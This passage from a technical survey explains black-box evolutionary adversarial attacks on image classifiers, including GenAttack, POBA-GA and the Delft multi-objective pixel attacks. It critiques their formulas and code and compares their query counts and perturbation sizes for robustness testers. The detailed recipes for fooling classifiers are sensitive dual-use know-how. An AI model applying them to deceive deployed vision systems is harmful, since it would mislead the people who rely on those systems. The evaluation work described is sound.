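| Consensus-based optimisation | 7.5% | 11.0% | 15.0% |
| (1+1) strategy | 4.3% | 4.8% | 5.9% |
| Gradient-estimating evolution strategy | 2.5% | 3.1% | 1.7% |
| Consensus hopping | 2.4% | 3.8% | 1.8% |

The budget was 40,000 queries on AlexNet and 10,000 on the other two. Differential evolution and consensus-based optimisation performed similarly, and both succeeded two to three times as often as the (1+1) strategy on VGG16 and AlexNet. The last two rows may understate how well their methods can perform. The study's default noise for both is 0.001 on a position scale from 0 to 1, or about a fifth of a pixel in an image 224 pixels wide. Unless the one-pixel test used a larger value, most samples landed on the pixel where they started, and neither method had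 much chance of finding a better one.

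## Changing every pixel within a fixed limit with a genetic algorithm

An attack with an L∞ limit may alter every pixel slightly, so it must set far more numbers than a one-pixel attack. *GenAttack* (Alzantot, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2018) used a genetic algorithm with a population of only six for this search. Its largest target was Inception-v3, an ImageNet network that takes 299 by 299 pixel images, so each candidate was a list of 268,203 numbers. Six candidates would be too few for differential evolution, whose steps depend on the differences between candidates, but a genetic algorithm's random mutations can change any entry even in a small population.

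Alzantot and colleagues presented *GenAttack* at the Genetic and Evolutionary Computation Conference in July 2019. By then it included two changes to the basic method for large images, described below.

### The basic algorithm

GenAttack is a targeted, score-based attack. It takes a picture, a target label t, an L∞ limit ε, a population size N, a mutation probability ρ and a step size α, and proceeds as follows:

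1. Make N noise patterns. Each entry receives, with probability ρ, a random value drawn uniformly from −αε to αε, and otherwise stays at zero.
2. Add each pattern to the picture, query the classifier and compute the fitness.
3. If the classifier gives the fittest candidate the label t, stop and return it.
4. Copy the fittest candidate unchanged into the next generation (elitism).
5. For each of the other N − 1 places, draw two parents at random, with fitter candidates more likely to be drawn.
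6. Build a child entry by entry, taking each value from one parent or the other at random.
7. Mutate the child by adding, with probability ρ for each entry, a new random value between −αε and αε.
8. Clip the child to the limit and to the legal pixel range, then return to step 2.

For MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10, Alzantot and colleagues set N to 6, ρ to 0.05 and α to 1, with a limit of 100,000 queries. Mutation therefore affected about 154 of the 3,072 entries in each CIFAR-10 child. For ImageNet without the two changes, they lowered ρ to 0.0001, which mutates about 27 of the 268,203 entries, and raised the limit to a million queries.

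With α at 1, one mutation can move an entry as far as the limit, so clipping happens often. An entry that has mutated twice from zero has a one in four chance of being at the limit. Having entries at the limit probably helps the attack, because on a model that is roughly linear near the picture, the most damaging change within an L∞ limit moves every entry to its positive or negative limit.

The official code, UCLA Networked & Embedded Systems Laboratory's *GenAttack* (2018), handles clipping slightly differently. It clips the picture before each query but not the stored noise, so a stored value can drift beyond the limit. Every picture the classifier receives is still within the limit. However, mutating an entry that is far outside the limit doesn't change the picture, and the entry may need several mutations to return to the allowed range.

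### Scoring the candidates and drawing parents

In the 2018 text, the fitness compares the target class with its strongest rival:

F(x) = log p_t(x) − log max_{j≠t} p_j(x)

The released code instead subtracts the log of the summed probabilities of all the other classes. This can change which candidate is fitter. Suppose candidate A gives the target class a probability of 0.10 and the leading class 0.60, while candidate B gives them 0.09 and 0.30. B is fitter under the formula with the maximum (−1.20 against −1.79 for A), but A is fitter under the formula with the sum (−2.20 against −2.31 for B).

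Alzantot and colleagues wanted a fitness that also rewards lowering the other classes' probabilities. Summing those probabilities cannot do this, because the sum always equals 1 − p_t and so ranks candidates exactly as p_t alone would. Using the largest of them instead adds information and makes the fitness positive exactly when the attack succeeds, so it suits the goal better.

The logarithm matters in either version because of how the code draws parents. It uses a softmax, which gives candidate i the selection probability

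s_i = exp(F_i/T) / Σ_j exp(F_j/T)

The exponential makes every weight positive, even when the fitness is negative. T, the temperature, determines how strongly the draw favours fitter candidates. A low temperature solves the problem in the first section's worked example, where similar scores gave nearly equal chances. For six candidates whose fitness falls in steps of 0.1, the selection probabilities are:

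| Fitness | T = 1 | T = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| −2.0 | 21% | 63% |
| −2.1 | 19% | 23% |
| −2.2 | 17% | 9% |
| −2.3 | 16% | 3% |
| −2.4 | 14% | 1% |
| −2.5 | 13% | 0.4% |

The code's command-line default for the temperature T is 0.1. The code draws the two parents independently, so both can be the same candidate. In this example, that happens for 46% of children at T = 0.1 and 17% at T = 1. Crossover then has no effect, and the child is a mutated copy of that candidate. At the default temperature, GenAttack therefore resembles a search that repeatedly makes small changes to its best candidate, with some mixing between candidates.

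### The printed crossover rule favours the worse parent

Crossover also depends on fitness. Alzantot and colleagues give the probability that an entry comes from the first parent as

p = F₁ / (F₁ + F₂)

This is sensible when both values are positive. If the first parent's value is −8 and the second's is −2, p is −8/−10, or 0.8, so the worse parent supplies 80% of the entries. Adding 10 to both values gives 2 and 8 and reduces p to 0.2, although neither candidate has changed. A ratio makes sense only on a scale with a meaningful zero, and a difference of logarithms has no meaningful zero for this purpose.

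The fault in the printed rule would affect every crossover in a targeted attack. With the maximum in the formula, the fitness is negative until the target becomes the most probable class, when the search stops. With the sum, the fitness is negative whenever p_t is below 0.5, and p_t is below 0.5 for every candidate that has not yet succeeded.

The released code uses the selection probabilities instead of the raw fitness, so p = s₁/(s₁ + s₂). The selection probabilities are always positive, and the fitter parent supplies the larger share on average. The next table compares the two rules at the default temperature.

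| Fitness of the two parents | Share from the worse parent, printed rule | Share from the worse parent, released code |
|---|---|---|
| −9.1 and −8.9 | 51% | 12% |
| −8 and −2 | 80% | almost 0% |
| −0.4 and −0.1 | 80% | 5% |

The first row is typical of an early generation, when the target has a probability of about one in ten thousand and the candidates have similar scores, so the printed rule is close to a coin toss. The rule does the most harm near the end, when the values approach zero and a small difference between them produces a large ratio.

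An implementation that follows the printed formula might still succeed, because selection and elitism would still favour good candidates. The only sign of the fault would then be a higher query count, which a tester could easily mistake for robustness in the model. The fault probably doesn't affect the published results, provided that Alzantot and colleagues ran the code they released.

### Evolving the noise on a smaller grid

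The first of the two changes for large images reduces the number of values to find. The search evolves noise on a grid of 96 by 96 points with three colour values each, or 27,648 values in total, and enlarges it to 299 by 299 before adding it to the picture. The paper gives the grid size as d′ = 96, which is the length of a side in the code. Crossover and mutation act only on the small grid, and the picture has 9.7 times as many values.

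The enlargement uses bilinear resizing, in which each new pixel is a weighted average of the four nearest grid points. Between neighbouring grid values of 0.05 and −0.05, the pixels a third and two thirds of the way across get about 0.017 and −0.017. Such an average always lies between the smallest and largest of its inputs, so if the grid values are within the limit, the enlarged pattern is too.

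The smaller grid also rules out noise that alternates from one pixel to the next, and wherever neighbouring grid points have opposite signs, the pixels between them stay well inside the limit. If smooth patterns are not enough to fool the network, the search fails however many queries it makes, so a tester who sees failures on a small grid should try a larger one before calling the model robust.

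Later work supports even coarser noise. *Yet another but more efficient black-box adversarial attack* (2019) divides the noise into square tiles and gives each tile a single colour change. The change doesn't blend from one tile to the next, so every pixel can change by the full amount allowed. The study used two evolution strategies, CMA-ES and a (1+1) strategy that draws its steps from a Cauchy distribution, for untargeted attacks on Inception-v3. The limit was again 0.05, with up to 10,000 queries per picture.

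| Evolution strategy | Tiles | Success rate | Average queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1+1) with Cauchy steps | 30 | 95.2% | 466 | 60 |
| (1+1) with Cauchy steps | 50 | 97.3% | 510 | 63 |
| CMA-ES | 30 | 98.9% | 589 | 232 |
| CMA-ES | 50 | 99.2% | 630 | 259 |

Over this range, the finer tiling succeeded slightly more often and took slightly more queries for both strategies, as expected if a coarse grid makes the search easier but excludes some solutions. These attacks were untargeted, so their query counts can't be used to compare the two strategies with GenAttack.

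### Taking smaller steps when the search stalls

The second change adapts the mutation settings. Large, frequent mutations help at the start, but when a candidate is already good, most of them do more harm than good. GenAttack therefore reduces both settings each time the search reaches a plateau, a long run of generations without progress. After k plateaus they are

ρ = max(0.1, 0.5 × 0.9^k)

α = max(0.15, 0.4 × 0.9^k)

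The mutation probability starts at 0.5 and reaches its floor of 0.1 at the 16th plateau. The step size starts at 0.4 and reaches its floor of 0.15 at the tenth. With a limit of 0.05, the largest mutation falls from 0.02 to 0.0075, while the number of grid values that mutate in each child falls from about 13,800 to about 2,800.

To detect a plateau, the code tracks the smallest gap among the candidates between the target's probability and the highest class probability. It registers a plateau after more than 100 consecutive generations without a new smallest gap if the gap is below 0.40, and after more than 300 if the gap is larger. The code also mutates every entry in the first ten generations, whatever the formula gives for ρ.

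Because of these waiting times, many runs end before ρ and α reach their floors. Reaching the floor for ρ takes at least 1,616 generations if every plateau is short and at least 4,816 if every plateau is long. The median successful attack on Inception-v3 lasted about 2,200 generations, which is enough for at most seven long plateaus. After seven plateaus, ρ is still 0.24 and α is 0.19. In such a run, the starting values of 0.5 and 0.4 matter more than the floors, although the floors are the values the user sets on the command line.

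### Queries and generations on undefended models

Alzantot and colleagues attacked only images that the network classified correctly, and chose a target label at random for each. They set the limits to match the average L∞ change made by ZOO, an earlier attack that estimates gradients. The networks are now dated, and the CIFAR-10 network was only 80% accurate.

| Pictures | L∞ limit | Median queries | Generations at five new queries each |
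|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.30 | 996 | 199 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.05 | 804 | 161 |
| ImageNet, without the two changes | 0.05 | 97,493 | 19,498 |
| ImageNet, with the two changes | 0.05 | 11,081 | 2,216 |

Without the two changes, the attack succeeded on all 1,000 MNIST pictures, 96.5% of 1,000 CIFAR-10 pictures and all 100 ImageNet pictures. The ImageNet result is compatible with a true success rate of about 96%, because the sample is small. The medians cover only successful attacks, but this makes little difference because nearly every attack succeeded.

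The first generation takes six queries and each later one takes five, because elitism copies over one candidate whose score is already known. The released code counts queries this way, as 5G + 1 for G generations, although it runs all six pictures through the network every time. The ImageNet figure of 11,081 fits this formula. The CIFAR-10 figure of 804 does not, but it is a multiple of six, so Alzantot and colleagues may have counted all six candidates there, which would make the median 134 generations. The two conventions give query counts that differ by about a fifth on identical runs.

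The number of queries does not depend only on the number of entries. Attacking a CIFAR-10 picture took fewer queries than attacking an MNIST digit, even though the picture has almost four times as many entries and the limit was much tighter. But from CIFAR-10 to ImageNet, the number of entries grew 87-fold and the median number of queries grew 121-fold when the search worked on the full picture.

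The two changes together reduced the ImageNet median by a factor of 8.8. The smaller grid cut the number of entries by a similar factor, 9.7, but it cannot be credited with the whole saving because the comparison also includes the effects of a gradually shrinking step size and a completely different starting mutation rate. The version without the changes mutated about 27 entries per child by up to 0.05, while the version with them mutated thousands by 0.02 or less.

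The code's instructions include one example in which the difference in mutation rate is smaller. Getting a picture of a squirrel classified as a parking meter took 74,171 queries on the full picture with a mutation rate of 0.005, and 11,696 with both changes, a factor of 6.3. This is one run on one picture, and it doesn't separate the effects of the two changes. The code has an option for each, so a tester can switch them on separately to see which matters for a given model.

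The same instructions use different settings from the paper. For MNIST and CIFAR-10, the population is 4 instead of 6, and α is 0.5 for MNIST and 0.25 for CIFAR-10 instead of 1. The MNIST command also sets ρ to 0.30 instead of 0.05. Both runs stop after 10,000 generations, which is about 30,000 queries with four candidates, while the limit in the paper was 100,000 queries. A report that cites GenAttack should therefore state the settings it used as well as the name of the attack.

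### Why the population is so small

A larger population explores more widely, so it usually needs fewer generations, but each generation takes more queries. Alzantot and colleagues measured this trade-off by running the attack on 20 images with different population sizes. Larger populations succeeded in fewer generations but used more queries in total, so the researchers chose a population size of six as a compromise.

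Each generation adds five queries with a population of six and 49 with a population of 50. To use no more queries overall, the larger population would have to finish in about a tenth as many generations, or about 226 instead of 2,216 for the median ImageNet attack. Selection at a low temperature makes this unlikely, because most of the 50 candidates would hardly ever become parents.

Twenty images are enough to show a large effect but not to distinguish a population of six from one of four or eight. The best size also depends on the mutation settings and the temperature, so the result may not hold for other values. A small population makes sense if each query costs money. But if the tester runs the model locally and can process 50 images at once, the number of generations determines the running time, and a larger population may finish sooner even though it makes more queries.

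### A re-implementation that lets the noise grow

Testers often run an attack from a library instead of the original code. MindArmour, a toolkit for testing the security of models, includes a version of GenAttack in Huawei's *Source code for mindarmour.attacks.black.genetic_attack* (2019). This version weights crossover by selection probabilities, as the original code does, so it avoids the fault in the printed formula. It differs from the original code in several ways that affect the results.

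The most serious problem is that the code applies the L∞ limit to the starting noise but not to the children. It clips the children only to the legal pixel range, so repeated mutations can push an entry past the limit. With the default settings, about a quarter of the entries start exactly at the limit of 0.15, and a single upward mutation can take one of them to as much as 0.18. Anyone using this version should measure the L∞ size of the change in each returned picture and count only those within the limit as successes.

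Huawei also drops the logarithms and uses the target's score minus the sum of the others. Suppose the model returns probabilities, and two candidates give the target 0.0001 and 0.0002. Their fitness values are −0.9998 and −0.9996. At the default temperature of 0.3, the second candidate is only 0.07% more likely to become a parent, although it gives the target twice the probability. With logarithms, it would be ten times as likely. Such small probabilities are normal early in a targeted attack, so selection without logarithms is almost random at that stage and progress depends almost entirely on elitism.

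Two smaller differences affect attacks on many pictures. The plateau counter does not reset between pictures, so with adaptive settings the second picture starts with the first picture's reduced mutation range. The query count includes all six candidates in every generation, so it is about 20% higher than the original code's count for the same run.

### Changes to selection, crossover and the starting population

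Other researchers have replaced parts of the genetic algorithm. *Gradient-Free Adversarial Attacks for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2020) uses tournament selection, which draws two candidates at random and makes the fitter one a parent. Only the order of the two scores matters, so scores can be negative and there is no temperature to tune. If the draws are independent, the best of six candidates is chosen 31% of the time and the worst 3%, regardless of the gaps between their scores. This favors the best candidate less than GenAttack's default does in the example above, where the best candidate had a 63% chance.

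The same study changes the crossover to keep most neighbouring pixels together, by cutting both parents along a line and joining part of one to the remaining part of the other. GenAttack's crossover picks a parent for each entry separately, so adjacent pixels, and even the three colour values of one pixel, can come from different parents. This usually breaks up a patch of noise that works only as a whole. Evolving on a smaller grid partly prevents this, because each grid value then controls a patch several pixels wide.

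In *An Improved Genetic Algorithm and Its Application in Neural Network Adversarial Attack*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2021) also focus on crossover and mutation, which they consider crucial to how well and how quickly a genetic algorithm searches. They use their modified algorithm to attack networks that return confidence scores, as GenAttack does.

A more radical change is to start from pictures perturbed against another model instead of from random noise. *Microbial Genetic Algorithm-based Black-box Attack against Interpretable Deep Learning Systems* (2023) attacks a classifier coupled to an interpreter, a second program that shows which parts of the picture led to the label. The perturbation has to change the label without making the interpreter's output look suspicious, so fewer perturbations qualify. The attack first runs a white-box method on a different model whose weights are available,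 and uses five of the resulting pictures as its initial population. If one of them fools the target, the search ends. Otherwise, the algorithm repeatedly compares two candidates, keeps the better one, and replaces the other with a mutated cross of the two.

The mutation rate is only 0.0001, which is reasonable when the starting pictures are already close to working. But the outcome then depends heavily on how similar the substitute model is to the target. A low query count may be due to a good substitute model rather than an efficient search, so a tester should also report how many starting pictures succeeded before any evolution.

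*GenGradAttack* also performs targeted attacks, combining a genetic algorithm with gradient-based updates of the noise. If the gradients come from the target model's weights, the attack is no longer black-box. If they are estimated from the model's outputs, the queries used to do so should be included in the attack's query count.

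## Making the change smaller as well as effective

GenAttack stops at the first perturbation that works within its L∞ limit, even if a much smaller one would also work. A tester who wants to know how small a change can fool a model needs a search that also tries to minimize the size of the change. The two aims conflict because the smallest possible change is to leave the image as it is, which doesn't fool the model.

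### Three ways to combine the two aims

Suppose an untargeted search has the four candidates below, with invented scores. The margin is the probability of the most likely wrong class minus that of the correct class, so a candidate succeeds when its margin is positive. Size ranges from 0 to 1.

| Candidate | Margin | Size | Margin − 0.5 × size | Margin − 1 × size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.15 | −0.30 |
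| B | 0.15 | 0.40 | −0.05 | −0.25 |
| C | −0.10 | 0.05 | −0.125 | −0.15 |
| D | 0.10 | 0.60 | −0.20 | −0.50 |

The simplest method is to score each candidate with a weighted sum, like the one Zarzecki and Arabas used. Here the score is margin − α × size. A, the largest of the four changes, scores highest when α is 0.5, and C, which doesn't fool the model, scores highest when α is 1. B is the smallest change that works, but it never scores highest, because it beats A only when α is above 0.9 and beats C only when α is below about 0.71. The five-pixel attack described earlier also used a weighted sum and had a similar problem, because its fitness function ranked many successful changes below no change at all.

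A search can also take the aims one after the other, which removes the need for a weight. It ranks failures by margin and successes by the size of the change, and places every success above every failure, which gives the order B, D, A, C. But a search that only shrinks its successes ends with margins close to zero, so rounding the pixel values to whole numbers may restore the correct label. A tester should therefore save the final picture as an ordinary image file and query the model with that file before counting a success.

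The remaining method keeps a set of candidates that balance the two aims differently. One candidate dominates another if it is at least as good on both aims and better on at least one. B dominates D because it has a larger margin and a smaller size. None of A, B and C dominates another, so these three form the Pareto front. The search improves the whole front, and the tester chooses from it afterwards, usually taking the smallest successful candidate, B. The drawback is that the search uses some of its population and queries on candidates like C, which are small but fail.

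### POBA-GA: success first, then size

Chen, Su and colleagues (2019), in *POBA-GA*, combine the first two methods in a score-based genetic algorithm. Its fitness is the margin alone until a candidate changes the label, and the margin minus a size penalty afterwards:

fitness = max_{j≠c} p_j − p_c, while the label is still correct

fitness = max_{j≠c} p_j − p_c − α Z(δ)/Z_max, once the label is wrong

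Z(δ) is a measure of size explained below, and Z_max is the largest size in the population in the generation of the first success. Chen and colleagues tried several values of α on ImageNet pictures and set it to 3. Values above 3 hardly reduced the size further, and at 3 the final margin was still about 0.9.

If implemented literally, this formula can rank the first successful candidate below every failure. A candidate that has just crossed the boundary with a margin of 0.05 and a size of 0.6 Z_max scores 0.05 − 1.8 = −1.75, while candidates that still fail incur no penalty and score between −1 and 0. POBA-GA fills the next generation with the best of the parents and children together, so it would discard the successful candidate and keep the failures. The paper's high success rates suggest that the code avoided this somehow. A simple remedy is to rank every success above every failure.

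The starting population consists of Gaussian noise patterns that differ in variance, number of noise points and point size. Patterns for ImageNet pictures have 5,000 to 15,000 points, and those for handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 pictures have 50 to 250. Each generation produces 50 children for ImageNet, for up to 400 generations, and 20 for the smaller pictures, for up to 100 generations.

The search chooses parents by roulette-wheel selection, in which a candidate's probability of being chosen is its fitness divided by the total fitness. Chen and colleagues illustrate the rule with six positive fitness values. Before the first success, however, every fitness is negative because the correct class is still the most probable, so the rule favours worse candidates. Three candidates with fitnesses of −0.6, −0.3 and −0.1 have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, so the one furthest from success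 is chosen six times as often as the nearest. Once the population contains both positive and negative fitnesses, the results are no longer probabilities. For example, fitnesses of 0.3, −0.2 and −0.2 give −300%, 200% and 200%.

GenAttack's crossover rule, as printed, has the same kind of fault. Here too the search would still progress, because the survival rule keeps the best candidates, but it would be slower. Subtracting the population's lowest fitness from every value before dividing, or using tournament selection, avoids the fault.

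Crossover uses a random binary mask with one entry per pixel. Where the mask is one, the first child takes its change from the first parent and the second child from the second parent; where it is zero, they swap. The three colour values of a pixel therefore stay together, whereas GenAttack could split them between parents. Each parent's change at a pixel goes to only one child, so crossover cannot reduce the total size of the two perturbations. If one child's perturbation is smaller than the average of its parents', the other's is larger by the same amount. The search shrinks the perturbation by keeping the smaller one.

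Mutation multiplies a few pixels of a child's perturbation by random factors between 0 and 2. This can weaken, remove or strengthen a change, but it cannot reverse the change's direction or affect a pixel whose perturbation is zero. A pixel that no starting pattern alters therefore stays unaltered for the whole run. Mutation is also very rare. Chen and colleagues set its probability to 0.001 for ImageNet and 0.003 for the smaller images, and in their pseudo-code this is the chance that a child mutates at all. An average run on an ImageNet network would then contain about four mutated children. POBA-GA thus mostly recombines its starting noise, and its performance depends heavily on that noise.

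The source of the starting patterns therefore matters, but the paper gives two accounts of it. In their review of earlier attacks, Chen and colleagues state that part of the starting population comes from pictures produced by white-box attacks. The seven sources they list are five gradient-based attacks, ordinary blur and speckle noise. In their method section, pseudo-code and experimental settings, they mention only random noise.

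If the white-box attacks used the target's own gradients, POBA-GA would not be a black-box attack, and its query counts would leave out most of the work. If they used a different model, the results would depend on how similar that model was to the target. The query counts suggest that the population started as random noise instead. On ImageNet networks the first success took about 500 queries on average, or about ten generations, whereas a population that already contained successful white-box images would have succeeded at once. The white-box passage may be left over from an earlier design. Anyone who cites POBA-GA as a black-box attack should still say that the starting population was random noise, and check that this is true of the implementation they ran.

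### A size measure shaped like the eye's response

Chen and colleagues argue that L0, L2 and L∞ all fit human vision badly. They altered 30 pixels of a small picture at nine increasing strengths and found that the two weakest versions looked alike, as did the three strongest, while the step from the fifth to the sixth was easy to see. They therefore measure each pixel's change on an S-shaped curve and add up the results:

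Z(δ) = Σ_pixels [ 1/(1 + e^(k₂ − k₁|δ_ab|)) − 1/(1 + e^(k₂)) ]

Here δ_ab is the change to the pixel in row a and column b, on a scale from 0 to 1. The second term makes an unchanged pixel count as zero. Chen and colleagues use k₁ = 10 and k₂ = 5.8 to imitate the eye, but k₁ = 15 and k₂ = 3 inside the search. For a single pixel the two settings give:

| Change to the pixel | Z, eye setting | Z, search setting | Squared change, as in L2 |
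|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.135 | 0.01 |
| 0.4 | 0.139 | 0.905 | 0.16 |
| 0.8 | 0.897 | 0.952 | 0.64 |

With the search setting, a change of 0.1 has a Z of 1/(1 + e^1.5) − 1/(1 + e^3) = 0.182 − 0.047 = 0.135. Reducing a change from 0.8 to 0.4 lowers Z by only about 5%, so the search gains almost nothing from halving a strong change but a great deal from reducing it to 0.1 or removing it. The eye setting has almost the opposite effect: a change of 0.1 counts as practically invisible, and one of 0.8 counts as more than six times as bad as one of 0.4. The argument about human vision therefore supports a measure that the search does not use. That argument is also based on only nine pictures and the researchers' own impressions of them.

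The search setting needs a different justification, and Chen and colleagues offer one from a direct test on VGG19, an ImageNet network. They ran POBA-GA for 100 generations with Z in the fitness and again with L2, and measured both sets of final perturbations by L2. Both versions succeeded on 96% of pictures with 5,000 queries, but the per-pixel L2 size was about a quarter smaller with Z (4.3e-06) than with L2 (5.7e-06).

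Surprisingly, minimising Z gives a smaller L2 than minimising L2 itself. Chen and colleagues suggest that Z exaggerates the differences between small perturbations, which makes selection between them easier. Another possibility is that the same α gives the two size measures different weights because they have different shapes, in which case minimising L2 with a larger α might work as well. A fair test would tune α separately for each measure.

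### What POBA-GA achieved

The main experiments used 1,000 pictures each from MNIST and CIFAR-10, and 250 from ImageNet. The table compares POBA-GA with AutoZOOM, a black-box attack that estimates gradients from queries and succeeded on every picture. Both attacks keep running after their first success to shrink the change.

| Pictures or network | POBA-GA success | POBA-GA queries, first success / total | POBA-GA size | AutoZOOM queries, first success / total | AutoZOOM size |
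|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100% | 94 / 423 | 3.0e-03 | 100 / 445 | 6.4e-03 |
| CIFAR-10 | 100% | 78 / 381 | 6.8e-05 | 86 / 103 | 7.2e-04 |
| ImageNet, VGG19 | 96% | 536 / 3,786 | 1.5e-05 | 1,686 / 4,647 | 6.2e-05 |
| ImageNet, ResNet50 | 98% | 492 / 3,614 | 1.4e-05 | 1,695 / 4,256 | 5.1e-05 |
| ImageNet, Inception-v3 | 95% | 471 / 3,573 | 1.7e-05 | 1,701 / 4,051 | 5.4e-05 |

POBA-GA's clearest advantage over AutoZOOM was on ImageNet, where it needed about a third as many queries to first fool the network. Its total query count there was less than a fifth lower, and on CIFAR-10 it used nearly four times as many queries in total as AutoZOOM, so the paper's claim that it needs fewer queries than other black-box attacks is too broad. POBA-GA did make smaller changes to the images than AutoZOOM in every comparison.

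POBA-GA made the smallest changes of the eight attacks tested on MNIST, but on CIFAR-10 four of the other seven made smaller ones. Chen and colleagues nevertheless write that it produced smaller changes than most attacks on both datasets. One of the four, the label-only Boundary Attack, reached 6.4e-06 on CIFAR-10, about a tenth of POBA-GA's figure. On the ImageNet networks the Boundary Attack's changes were 40 to 67 times smaller than POBA-GA's, though it used 125,000 queries per picture and had success rates of only 70% to 72%. The number of queries may explain much of the difference in size, since Chen and colleagues report that POBA-GA reached 8.1e-07 with α set to 10 and 54,000 queries.

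The absolute sizes are hard to rely on. The size on VGG19 is 1.5e-05 in the main results but 4.3e-06 in the comparison of size measures, and the roughly 1,200 extra queries used in that comparison seem too few to explain the gap. The success rates are also hard to compare. GenAttack's rates count only perturbations within a fixed limit, while POBA-GA has no limit beyond the noise it starts with, so its 96% means only that it found some change that worked. Chen and colleagues also chose their pictures at random and do not mention removing those the network already misclassified.

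Targeted attacks succeeded less often, at 82% on VGG19, 84% on ResNet50 and 80% on Inception-v3. These figures are based on 50 pictures, so the differences between the networks are too small to be meaningful.

### Keeping a front of trade-offs

Bartlett, Liem and Panichella (2023), at Delft University of Technology, compare two untargeted attacks in *On the Strengths of Pure Evolutionary Algorithms in Generating Adversarial Examples*. The attacks use the same moves but have different objectives. Pixel-SOO has a single objective, to fool the model. Pixel-MOO adds a separate objective, to minimise the number of changed pixels (the L0 size of the change).

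Both attacks minimise the first objective, which is the gap between the two highest class probabilities while the label is unchanged. After the label changes, the objective becomes the negative of the new label's probability, so Pixel-SOO continues to search for changes that increase the model's confidence in the wrong label.

A candidate is a list of altered pixels, each with a row, a column and a new colour, and the list can grow or shrink. To make a child, the search picks one of three moves with equal probability:

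- Add one altered pixel, with a 50% chance of a second, then a 25% chance of a third, and so on. The new colour is the original plus Gaussian noise.
- Delete one altered pixel, provided the list holds at least two.
- Change colours with the differential evolution formula, using F = 0.8.

The third move usually does little more than paint pixels black. Its formula combines the colours of three other candidates at the same position. If one of them has not altered that pixel, the algorithm substitutes black for its colour, so that the formula cannot simply restore the original. With a few dozen alterations among 50,176 pixels, usually none of the three has altered the pixel, and the formula gives black plus 0.8 times the difference between black and black, which is black. In their later work, the Delft researchers notice that their perturbations drift toward black. Most of the useful searching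 probably comes from adding and deleting pixels.

Pixel-SOO keeps the best 20 of its 20 parents and 20 children. Pixel-MOO sorts its 40 parents and children into successive fronts. The first front holds every candidate that no other candidate dominates, the second holds those that no other dominates once the first front is removed, and so on. Pixel-MOO then fills the next population front by front, starting with the first.

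Bartlett and colleagues tested both on 50 ImageNet pictures and five networks, with up to 400 generations and ten runs per picture. On VGG16, both attacks fooled the network on all 50 pictures in at least one run. The averages show the trade:

| On VGG16 | Pixel-SOO | Pixel-MOO |
|---|---|---|
| Changed pixels | 67 | 54 |
| Generations | 32 | 90 |
| Queries, at 20 per generation | 640 | 1,800 |

Changing 13 fewer pixels thus took nearly three times as many queries. On each of the five networks, Pixel-MOO changed significantly fewer pixels on 31 to 36 of the 50 pictures, but Pixel-SOO succeeded significantly more often on 6 to 17 of them. Results for individual pictures vary far more than the averages do. On VGG16, Pixel-MOO needed to change 6 pixels in one picture and 140 in another.

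The choice of pictures helped both attacks. Bartlett and colleagues kept only those that VGG19 labelled correctly with a probability between 0.8 and 0.9, because more confident predictions might be too hard to change. They do not describe a similar check for the other four networks, which may have misclassified some of the pictures before they were perturbed.

### The comparison with BMI-FGSM

Bartlett and colleagues also conclude that their attacks outperform BMI-FGSM, which uses a population to estimate the sign of the gradient. In their test on VGG16, BMI-FGSM fooled the network on only 11 of 50 pictures and altered 8,872 pixels on average. The test does not support the conclusion well.

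Bartlett and colleagues gave BMI-FGSM a population of 20, although they describe it as a method that needs hundreds of candidates and thousands of iterations. The BMI-FGSM code also seems to have handled the pictures wrongly. It labelled an unaltered photograph of a grey fox as a garbage truck, which they attribute to possible differences in preprocessing. It recorded a success after zero generations for another picture and could not load a third. If the pictures were badly prepared, BMI-FGSM was not tested under the same conditions as the other two attacks.

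Comparing the attacks by the number of pixels changed (L0) also puts BMI-FGSM at a disadvantage, because it makes faint changes to many pixels while the Delft attacks make strong changes to a few. L∞, which measures the largest change to any pixel, would favour BMI-FGSM. The running times aren't comparable either, because BMI-FGSM ran on an ordinary processor and the others ran on graphics cards. The experiment does show that BMI-FGSM, in that configuration, is a poor choice for a budget of 8,000 queries.

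### More algorithms, and a clean-up step

*Multi-objective differential evolution in the generation of adversarial examples* (Bartlett, Liem and Panichella, 2024) extended the work to 150 pictures and five algorithms, with up to 600 generations. It used GADE as the single-objective algorithm in place of Pixel-SOO, and NSGA-II_DE, which sorts candidates into fronts, in place of Pixel-MOO. It also tested MOEA/D_DE, which splits the problem into many weighted sums with different weights, and two algorithms from an existing family of "many-objective" methods, NSGA-III_DE and AGE-MOEA_DE. That family was designed for problems with more than two or three aims, but the study used only the same two aims, so it does not show how these methods perform on the problems they were made for.

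GADE fooled the networks significantly more often than any of the other algorithms. NSGA-II_DE changed the fewest pixels, but GADE came second, ahead of three algorithms that explicitly minimized the number. MOEA/D_DE changed the most. Including size as an objective evidently doesn't guarantee a small change, since a search with two objectives divides its population between them and may run out of generations before it does well on either.

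The most useful result concerns what happens after the search. Bartlett and colleagues added a clean-up step that picks an altered pixel at random and moves its colour back toward the original in steps of 20%, querying the model after each. If the correct label returns, the step undoes the last move and tries another pixel. If the pixel gets all the way back, it leaves the list. The clean-up ends after 30 failures without a success in between, or after 100,000 iterations. For one picture of a Welsh springer spaniel, it gave:

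| Algorithm | Pixels before | Pixels after | Colour difference before | Colour difference after | Clean-up time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GADE | 28 | 3 | 7,438 | 1,086 | 34 |
| NSGA-II_DE | 16 | 2 | 4,719 | 549 | 18 |
| NSGA-III_DE | 20 | 5 | 4,875 | 1,268 | 19 |
| AGE-MOEA_DE | 48 | 9 | 12,884 | 2,692 | 44 |
| MOEA/D_DE | 6,098 | 3 | 1,550,187 | 415 | 4,893 |

In the paper's table, the number of changed pixels fell by 75% or more for every algorithm. The text gives reductions of 42.86% in colour and 40% in pixels, which match no row of the table. MOEA/D_DE had by far the largest perturbation before the clean-up and the smallest colour difference after it, but its clean-up took well over an hour.

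On this picture, the clean-up affected the final size much more than the choice of search algorithm did. This suggests that testers could produce few-pixel attacks with little computation by running a single-objective search until it succeeds and then trimming the result. The queries used for trimming count toward the total. Because trimming only removes changes the search made, it ends with a perturbation that it cannot reduce further, but a smaller one may exist at other positions.

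### Whether people notice

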